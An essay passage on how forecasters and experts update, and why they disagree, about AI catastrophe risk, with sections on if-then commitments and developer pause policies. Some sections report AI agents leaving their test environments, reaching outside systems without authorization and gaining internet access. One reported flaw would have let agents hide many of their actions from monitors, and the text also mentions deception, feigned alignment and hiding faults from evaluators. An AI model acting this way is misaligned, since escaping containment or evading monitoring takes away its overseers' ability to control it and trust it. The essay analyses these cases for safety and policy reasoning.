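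Stubbornness may explain why the participants moved so little, but Bayesians might not have moved much either. In four months of discussion, the participants heard many arguments but got few new observations. When people accept the same likelihood ratios, the ratio between their odds stays the same however long they talk. Stubbornness is a better explanation if some participants had information that the others lacked, and the others ignored it.

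Several participants blamed the format. In comments on the announcement, one said they had often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four results in AI. Three are scores on standard tests of language models, and the fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

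| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The Olympiad result alone favors the experts by about 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1, but this overstates the experts' advantage because rapid AI progress in general made all four results more likely.

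The experts lost that advantage on other subjects. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The correlations between participants' accuracy on these short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risks, including extinction, were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither the concerned camp nor the skeptics can cite the scores as a reason to believe their side.

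This was a weak test, though. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change. With so little difference in skill, even a real connection between skill and views on extinction would be hard to detect. A score that combines forecasts about AI with forecasts about hydrogen prices can also make someone who understands AI well look average.

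More questions will resolve in 2030, and the groups disagreed on some of them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%.

### Forecasts of capability in 2026

A newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, superforecasters and members of the public. In mid-2025 the panelists predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The panelists answered again between April 20 and May 11, 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the two rounds.

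Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, so the gap between the public and the experts widened.

On some questions, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. Asked when an AI model would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Asked when most panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, assuming they do so before 2100, the median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert 2050.

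Evidence probably explains part of this. When the survey began, the longest tasks that any model completed 80% of the time took a human expert 1.5 hours. Both groups expected that figure to reach about 3.5 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. If progress keeps exceeding everyone's forecasts, the people who expected the least progress will have to revise their views the most.

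But these groups are not the concerned and skeptical camps. Among the experts, 57.5% expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, as did 69.8% of the superforecasters. Silver's scale also ranks technologies by importance, whether their effects are good or bad, so someone can raise their rating of AI from the level of electricity to that of agriculture without becoming more afraid of it.

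### Forecasts of catastrophe

Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the panelists estimated the probability that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts' median estimate is 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains a capable assistant. The median rises to 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly and can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

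Suppose someone holds the experts' median views, which put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. If they then moved 20 percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one, this large change in their view of AI progress would raise their overall probability of catastrophe by only 0.2 × (10% − 2%) = 1.6 percentage points. Two people can therefore come to agree completely about the speed of progress and still give very different probabilities of catastrophe, if they disagree about what happens once AI is highly capable.

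The panelists' written explanations show a disagreement of this kind. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. But some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before one killed 10% of humanity. The superforecasters' low estimates of extinction don't mean they think AI is harmless. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%.

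The surveys do not show whether estimates of catastrophe have converged since 2022. The panel's members differ from the tournament's, and they answered for particular scenarios. The first question the panel repeated was about AI's importance. No published survey appears to have asked the same concerned and skeptical people again about an AI-caused existential catastrophe after several years of new evidence.

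The closest thing to a repeated measure is an eight-week study conducted in 2023. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 11 concerned and 11 skeptical participants work together on their disagreement. The concerned median fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptical median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. In log odds, the gap shrank from 8.4 doublings to 7.7. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the growing attention that governments and the public were paying to AI risk, so much of the change was not a response to the other camp's arguments. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason.

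The wording of a question can matter more than such changes. According to a reader's comment on the institute's announcement, in a survey of the public connected with the 2022 tournament, people who estimated the risk of extinction as odds gave figures about a million times lower than people who used percentages. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised staff, and guessed that it was smaller among the tournament's own participants. Still, anyone comparing surveys should first check that the questions are the same.

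### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how estimates changed in a single evening in March 2026, based on 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard and then answered objections for about 35 minutes in a conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin. The audience also asked questions.

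The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. People chose among seven ranges. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. The effect depended on how much people already knew about the arguments:

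| Familiarity, by their own account | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the event, familiarity was not significantly correlated with people's estimates. Afterwards, those who knew more gave lower estimates on average. People who started with similar estimates therefore diverged after hearing the same talk, though they may still have agreed about its merits. An argument that someone has already taken into account should have a likelihood ratio close to 1 when they hear it again, so the talk may have changed newcomers' estimates more because its arguments were new to them.

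The experts' downward movement comes from two people, too few to show a trend. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections. One such objection is that language models learn from human writing and so may be better placed to interpret human goals.

The survey had no comparison group, and one of its two authors gave the talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report higher estimates after a talk about danger, although their answers were anonymous. They also calculate that the data are 3,734 times as probable under the best-fitting rate of upward moves as they would be if people who changed their answers were equally likely to raise or lower them. This makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not rule out social pressure.

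The event also attracted few people like the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration. The audience's median estimate was already about 50%, while the median in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5% on a similar question. The results are some evidence that a talk can change the views of people new to the subject, at least for an evening, but they don't show that it would persuade someone who has studied the arguments and rejected them.

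### Agents that left their tests

In 2026, AI agents reached outside systems without authorization during tests. The cases made public in July came too late to affect the panel's answers about catastrophe.

One reading is that the agents showed a sign of misaligned goals, because they pursued an objective past the limits people had set. Another is that containment and test design failed, because developers left a way out and a capable system took it while trying to finish its task.

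Suppose Petra again starts at 25% and Quentin at 1% on whether more capable AI systems will be dangerous. Petra favors the first reading. She thinks such an incident had a 60% probability if those systems will be dangerous and 20% if they will be safe, so her likelihood ratio is 3 and she moves from 25% to 50%. Quentin favors the second reading and thinks the incident had a 60% probability either way, so his ratio is 1 and he stays at 1%. The gap between them has grown from 24 to 49 percentage points.

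Quentin's probability could even fall if he considered the response as well as the incident. Suppose he thinks people are more likely to tighten controls quickly in a world where they will keep AI safe. If the incident and response together have a likelihood ratio of 0.8 for him, his probability falls to 0.8%. The supporters of nuclear power who became more confident after engineers contained a breakdown may have reasoned similarly.

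Both readings can also be true of the same incident. Containment has to fail before any agent can get out, whatever its goals, so the escape alone is weak evidence about those goals. Stronger evidence would come from knowing whether the agent's instructions or the test's scoring encouraged what it did, whether it had been told that the outside system was off limits, and whether it concealed its actions. A repeat after developers had repaired the test would be more informative still. If Quentin gives such a repeat a 5% probability when systems are safe and 50% when they are dangerous, seeing it would raise his probability that they are dangerous from 1% to about 9%.

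Some participants in the 2023 collaboration had said in advance how they would react to a related kind of evidence: at least four published demonstrations of AI models pursuing sub-goals that are useful for almost any purpose, such as acquiring resources. Neither a skeptic using the pseudonym Gus nor a concerned participant, Ume, expected to update much. Gus thought people would respond sensibly, answering, "To me this just means AI will not be trusted to be agentic." Ume already assumed that models could behave this way, because such a demonstration would not be difficult to produce.

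### A forecasting question about autonomous capabilities

The 2023 participants also considered a stronger form of evidence. They forecast whether the testing organization now called METR, or a similar project, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources effectively, and evade deactivation outside the laboratory.

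Unauthorized access to an outside system does not by itself meet this condition. It comes closest to the part about acquiring resources, but an agent that gets into someone else's computer may still be easy to switch off. The question also requires an evaluator to reach a conclusion about all three abilities. METR's measurements of the length of tasks a model can complete do not answer the question, because a model could do a day of programming without being able to survive on its own.

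We can work out how each camp expected to read a positive answer. The median skeptic gave it a 1% chance, and would then have put the probability of existential catastrophe at 1%, compared with 0.10% after a negative answer. If one person held all three views, that person's starting probability would be

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.10% ≈ 0.109%

This corresponds to odds of about 1 to 916. A positive answer would change the odds to 1 to 99, so the implied likelihood ratio is about 9. The table gives the same calculation for the other figures Rosenberg and colleagues report. The table includes an earlier version of the question, which participants answered in ten minutes instead of an hour, and a question about whether developers would try to disable an expensive AI system after it sought power.

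| Question and group | Chance of "yes" | Catastrophe if "yes" | Catastrophe if "no" | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, one hour: concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1.1 |
| Autonomy, one hour: skeptical | 1% | 1% | 0.10% | 9 |
| Autonomy, ten minutes: concerned | 40% | 20% | 12% | 1.4 |
| Autonomy, ten minutes: skeptical | 1% | 0.25% | 0.15% | 1.7 |
| Disabling a system: concerned | 30% | 30% | 17.8% | 1.6 |
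| Disabling a system: skeptical | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 1.6 |

All these ratios are above 1, so neither camp expected a positive answer to be reassuring, and the condition for polarization is not met. After an hour's thought, the skeptics expected to react much more strongly to a positive answer about autonomy than the concerned participants did. The concerned participants already thought such abilities fairly likely, so finding them would change their views little. But the skeptics gave a positive answer only a 1% chance, so when Rosenberg and colleagues weighted each possible change of mind by its probability, the question was more informative for the concerned group.

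The ratios are rough, because each combines medians that may come from different people. They also vary a lot with the time people spent. The skeptics' ratio for the autonomy question rose from 1.7 to 9, although the wording was almost the same. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that people may not update as they predict, and that two people may imagine different events when answering the same question. A skeptic might picture a model that meets the criteria only technically, while a concerned person pictures one that resists a government's attempts to turn it off.

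The skeptics should raise their estimates of risk even if the autonomy question only comes close to a positive answer. If someone with their median views now gave a positive answer a 50% chance, that person's probability of catastrophe would rise from 0.11% to 0.55%. A concerned person who made the same revision would go only from 23.3% to 23.9%. No published follow-up seems to show whether the participants have revised their forecasts in this way.

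### Merging, polarization or neither

On capabilities, the 2026 panel looks like the beginning of weak merging. Experts and superforecasters now give similar forecasts for the next few years, and the superforecasters have moved further. On catastrophe, there is too little evidence to say whether opinions are merging or polarizing. The small convergence in 2023 is not the kind the theorems describe, because the two medians moved in opposite directions, which cannot happen when people accept the same likelihood ratios. The reactions to the 2026 incidents cannot show whether opinions merged or polarized without estimates from before and after.

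A better test may come in 2030. The question the skeptics ranked most informative was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would by then put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 5% or more, up from about 0.4%. A rise that large requires a combined likelihood ratio of about 13. A concerned person who started at 20% and accepted the same ratio would end at about 77%, so the gap between the two would grow from about 20 percentage points to 72. Newspapers might well report that the camps had polarized, although the gap in log odds would be unchanged.

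## Can people who will not converge still agree on what to do?

The two people at 0.12% and 20% may have to decide what to do about AI long before their probabilities converge, if they ever do. But two people can make the same decision without having the same probability.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cause a loss L, and a person gives it probability p. The expected loss is pL. A precaution that removes a fraction r of the expected loss saves prL on average, so it is worth its cost C if prL is greater than C, or

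p > C / (rL)

Suppose a precaution removes a tenth of the risk, and L is 100,000 times the precaution's cost. The precaution is then worth taking for anyone whose probability is above 0.01%.

| Cost | Threshold | Person at 0.12% | Person at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | accepts | accepts |
| 10 | 0.1% | accepts | accepts |
| 100 | 1% | refuses | accepts |
| 1,000 | 10% | refuses | accepts |
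| 3,000 | 30% | refuses | refuses |

The person at 0.12% would pay up to 12 for this precaution, and the person at 20% would pay up to 2,000. They disagree about whether to take it only if it costs between 12 and 2,000, but many of the measures people argue about, such as a long halt in development, may fall in that range.

Rosenberg and colleagues report that many skeptics in the 2023 collaboration considered their own forecasts worryingly high. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance. That is right for cheap precautions, but in the example, a person at 1% would pay at most 100, while a person at 25% would pay up to 2,500. The median skeptic's forecast was also well below 1%, so these remarks are evidence that skeptics support some precautions, not that they would support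 everything the concerned camp wants.

People can also disagree about r and L. If the person at 0.12% thinks the precaution would remove only a thousandth of the risk, the threshold for a cost of 1 rises to 1%, and that person rejects even the lowest-cost version. If L includes everyone who might ever live, it becomes so large that almost any precaution passes, including opposite ones. For example, a halt might prevent one disaster but make another more likely by giving a less careful developer the lead. Multiplying both effects by an enormous L does not help anyone decide whether to halt.

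The two camps' forecasts are closer over longer periods. The median skeptic gave a 30% probability that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make human life very bad, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. A precaution that kept working for centuries might therefore appeal to both. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic did not expect this until 2450. A skeptic who expects to have four centuries has a good reason to wait for better or cheaper precautions.

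### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated precaution if a stated capability or danger appears. It lets people postpone the precaution without giving it up. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his main example, the trigger is an AI model's ability to guide a malicious novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. A developer may release a model with that ability only if determined users reliably fail to get such help from it, and may store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it. A developer that cannot meet these conditions has to wait until it can.

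Karnofsky thinks such a promise could appeal to people who expect the ability soon, because they expect the promise to trigger the precautions. It could also appeal to people who think the ability is far off, because they expect the promise to require little more than tests.

We can check this using the 2023 forecasts about autonomous capabilities. Suppose Quentin holds the skeptics' median views. He gives a 1% chance that evaluators will find these capabilities by 2030, and his probability of catastrophe would be 1% if they did and 0.10% if they did not. Petra holds the concerned group's median views. She gives a 25% chance of the finding, and her probability of catastrophe would be 25% with it and 22.8% without it. Suppose also that a precaution has the same r and L as before and costs 50, so it is worth taking if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.5%. Quentin's current probability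 is 0.11%, so he refuses the precaution today. A positive finding would raise his probability to 1%, so he can promise in advance to take the precaution if that happens.

Quentin expects the promise to be worth 0.01 × (100 − 50) = 0.5, and he accepts it if the tests cost him less than that. Petra expects it to be worth 0.25 × (2,500 − 50), or about 610. As with Miller and Sanchirico's bets, both sides expect to gain.

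Petra would gain much more from taking the precaution immediately, which she values at about 2,290. If the promise lapsed in 2030, it would give her only about a quarter of that, because she thinks most of the danger is in futures where evaluators find nothing by then. An if-then commitment is a good compromise for her only if the trigger is likely to come before the catastrophe.

When the results arrive, Petra and Quentin need to agree only on whether the trigger has occurred. This is close to weak merging, in which people agree only about the next few observations. But to write and carry out the promise, they also have to agree on what some of those observations mean.

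### Choosing the trigger

Ideally, evaluators would give novices a model and basic equipment, and see whether they produced a weapon more often than a control group without the model. Nobody can safely run that experiment, but Karnofsky describes several substitutes. Participants could do similar laboratory work with a harmless pathogen. A human expert could play a future model and advise novices over chat, which would show where advice helps most. The most common tests, such as asking the model questions about biology, are much easier than making a weapon.

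An easy test is more informative when a model fails it than when it passes. Suppose every model with the dangerous ability passes, and so do 60% of models without it. A failure then rules out the ability. A pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.6, or about 1.67, which would raise Petra's probability from 25% to 36% and Quentin's from 1% to 1.7%.

This is roughly what happened to Anthropic, which adopted a set of if-then commitments called the Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. It hoped that its thresholds would help create a consensus about risk, but Anthropic (2026) reported that this mostly had not happened. Its models pass most quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results don't strongly support the claim that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such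 studies take so long that stronger models are available by the end.

Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. Karnofsky recommends a buffer of this kind, so that precautions begin when tests suggest the dangerous ability is near. The policy also led Anthropic to develop better filters for dangerous requests, and other developers adopted similar frameworks within months. These are successes, although Anthropic is assessing its own policy. But the company also says that, because it was uncertain, it had a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act. A buffer helps a developer that has already decided to be cautious, but it does little to persuade people who interpret the test results differently.

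Some people think the triggers have already occurred. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines commitments someone might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if a model seemed to deceive people or pretended to be aligned. It argues that models have since done or nearly done everything on its list, so companies should pause. However, it is easy to choose triggers after seeing what happened, and a skeptic could list warning signs that have not appeared.

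Writing the trigger in advance does not always prevent this dispute. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stricter safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company replaced this threshold in October 2024 with a checkpoint that leads to more testing. It no longer thought that such abilities, at the level it had first considered, required those safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell whether this was a sensible correction or a way out of an inconvenient promise without judging how dangerous the abilities are, which is what people already disagreed about.

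### What counts as crossing the threshold

Even a numerical threshold can have several meanings. In February 2026, Anthropic set a threshold for models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. In April it explained that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. In July it added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. Suppose AI tools double the pace of research just as other causes halve it. Petra might say the model has crossed the threshold, and Quentin could point to the July version and say it has not.

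Earlier in February, Anthropic (2026) had determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a previous version of this threshold. It added that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

The February revision also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic had previously promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk, and its own protections fall short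 of theirs.

These conditions are harder to observe than a test result, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to know whether they hold. In the first situation, the promise also ends if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead.

Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he pushed for the change and takes significant responsibility for it. He points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, but accepts that the company is responsible for giving people the impression that it had made a binding promise to pause. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, objects that the revision broke promises that many people had relied on. The new policy calls for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so Mowshowitz concludes that the policy depends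 on trust. The policy acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

Developers can also pause without having promised to. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. If they are willing but not required, the decision depends on what looks wrong to them, and nobody else can count on it in advance.

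### When to resume

People who agree to stop also need to agree on when to start again. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying in August that its largest planned training run would stay on hold while the company tested its safeguards and established "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI did not say in that statement how much evidence would be enough.

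In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1, after OpenAI tightened security, blocked internet access, and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. If Quentin blames such incidents on poor containment, these changes address the cause as he sees it. If Petra blames them on the models' goals, better containment gives her no reason to think the goals have improved. She might still agree to resume training if she thinks the containment would hold whatever the models' goals are, but she would need different evidence before agreeing to release the models.

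OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar division. The company relies mainly on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment once people are using the model. Each stage requires a safety review. OpenAI's own advisory group may take part in these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

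Outside reviewers could make such decisions more credible to people who don't trust the developer's judgment. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another organization that evaluates AI safety, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this when they published their findings in October. A commitment could require such verification before work resumes, and name the reviewer in advance. Petra and Quentin would then have to agree on the reviewer, which may be easier than agreeing on the risk. But reviewers also interpret evidence using their own likelihoods, and Anthropic notes in its policy that no well-established organizations or procedures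 exist for reviewing a developer's whole case for safety.

### Agreeing on likelihoods beforehand

Before a test, Petra and Quentin can write down how probable they think each result is if more capable systems will be dangerous, and how probable it is if they will be safe. Suppose the test is whether agents will leave a restricted environment, and they use the same figures as for the 2026 incidents. Petra gives an escape a 60% probability if systems will be dangerous and 20% if they will be safe. If no agent escapes, her likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.8, or 1/2, so she has to lower her probability of danger from 25% to 14% and can't later dismiss the result as meaningless. Quentin gives an escape a 60% probability in both cases, so neither result would change his mind. They can see before running the test that they need a different one.

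Writing likelihoods down also makes it harder to judge a test by its result, as the students in the death-penalty experiment may have done.

But people's figures may change when they think for longer, as the skeptics' did on the autonomy question. Tests can also become outdated. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024 because fixed tests might miss new risks or be too strict, and because its most accurate tests changed often. Petra and Quentin could write new likelihoods for each new test, but not for a result that nobody thought of.

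### Testing the tests

Developers can measure how often a test detects a fault by building systems with known faults and counting the detections. The detection rate can then be learned from repeated trials, like the bias of a coin. Suppose Petra's starting view is equivalent to having seen 8 detections and 1 miss, and Quentin's to 1 detection and 8 misses. If the test detects 18 of 20 planted faults, Petra gives it a 90% chance of detecting the next one, and Quentin gives it 66%. If it detects 180 of 200, their figures are 90% and 87%. They then nearly agree on this likelihood, even if they still disagree about whether any real system is dangerous.

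This works only if real faults resemble the planted ones. Suppose the test detects 90% of planted faults and raises a false alarm for 10% of sound systems. If Petra expects it to work equally well on real faults, a pass lowers her probability of a fault from 25% to 3.6%. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the test would flag real faults no more often than it flags sound systems, because they differ so much from the planted ones, a pass lowers it only to 15.6%. Planting more faults of the same kind would not reduce this doubt. A model that has learned to hide its faults from evaluators may be very different from one in which a researcher has planted a fault.

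There is some evidence that deliberate attacks reveal weaknesses in safeguards. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in its defenses when they tried to break out, and the company fixed them. This doesn't show how many flaws such attacks miss. Engineers could estimate this better by planting flaws and repeating the attacks, though the estimate would apply only to similar flaws.

### Joint experiments and bets

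People who disagree can also design an experiment together, so that neither side can later call it unfair. The 2023 collaboration is the closest example, although its participants looked for forecasting questions instead of designing experiments. Each camp learned to summarize the other's arguments well, but the answer to one of the best questions they found would close only about 5% of the gap between them on average.

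Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two camps mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned group's most informative questions were about alignment and research on it, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI systems to gain power. One experiment may therefore not be enough for both. But the skeptics, who were usually not persuaded by theoretical arguments, said they would respond to real demonstrations of the dangerous capabilities those arguments predict, and the concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years passed without any. It might therefore be worth running an experiment in which such capabilities could appear and which both sides agreed was a fair test. It would have to be quick, or its results could be about models that were already out of date, as happened with Anthropic's laboratory trial.

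Bets encourage people to state their probabilities carefully, because a careless statement can cost them money. But a bet on a test result depends only on how probable the result is, not on what the result would imply about the hypothesis. In the earlier example of the reversed test, Petra and Quentin assign the same probability to each result, so they would have nothing to bet on, even though the results make their opinions about the hypothesis diverge.

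Another problem with a direct bet on catastrophe is that nobody could collect the winnings. The usual solution is for the skeptic to pay first. Suppose Quentin, at 0.12%, gives Petra $100 now, and she agrees to repay $110 at the end of the century if no catastrophe has happened. Petra, at 20%, expects to repay $88 on average, while Quentin expects to receive about $109.87. But over so many decades, interest and the chance that one of them dies or refuses to pay would matter far more than the difference in their probabilities.

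They could instead bet on something that will be known soon, such as whether, by 2030, the median superforecaster will put the probability of AI-caused extinction at 5% or more. Each camp thought it would learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds. But the bet would reward predicting other people's opinions, and those opinions may be wrong.

### Ranges of belief and plausibility

Some of the disagreement might come from asking people for a single probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends also asking how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is.

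He uses the example of a person who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. The person knows that at least one of the six sides has a star, so the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The probability estimated from the three visible sides is 1/3.

In general, a person divides a total of 1 among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N). This allows two people to have very different probabilities but the same Belief:

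| | C (Belief) | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned person | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

These two people agree on the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about the strength of the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. Lohn chose the figures to show what is possible and does not claim that they describe the real camps. He thinks the concerned group's arguments suggest a high C and the skeptics' arguments suggest a high N, in which case the two groups would disagree about Belief too.

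The result also depends on the formula used to turn the three numbers into a probability. Lohn's formula leaves out ignorance. Another common method divides it equally between the two outcomes, which would put the skeptic at about 25% and the concerned person at about 50%. For the same answers, the two probabilities differ by a factor of about 250 under Lohn's formula and about 2 under the other method.

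Combining experts' opinions causes similar difficulties. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because each gives evidence for a catastrophe and neither gives evidence against it. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the combined Belief is only 3% under Yager's rule, which counts conflict between experts as ignorance, or 4.2% under Dempster's rule, which removes the conflict and rescales what is left. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming. He also says that people may estimate Belief and Plausibility less accurately than probability, since they have had less practice, and that he has not yet seen anyone apply these measures to AI risk.

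A range also does not determine a decision. The precaution that costs 100 has a threshold of 1%. The skeptic and the concerned person would both refuse it if they used Belief, and both accept it if they used Plausibility. They must therefore choose the same rule before they can agree, and someone who favors the precaution has an obvious reason to choose Plausibility. The precaution that costs 1 avoids this problem because its threshold of 0.01% is below even their shared Belief of 0.05%.
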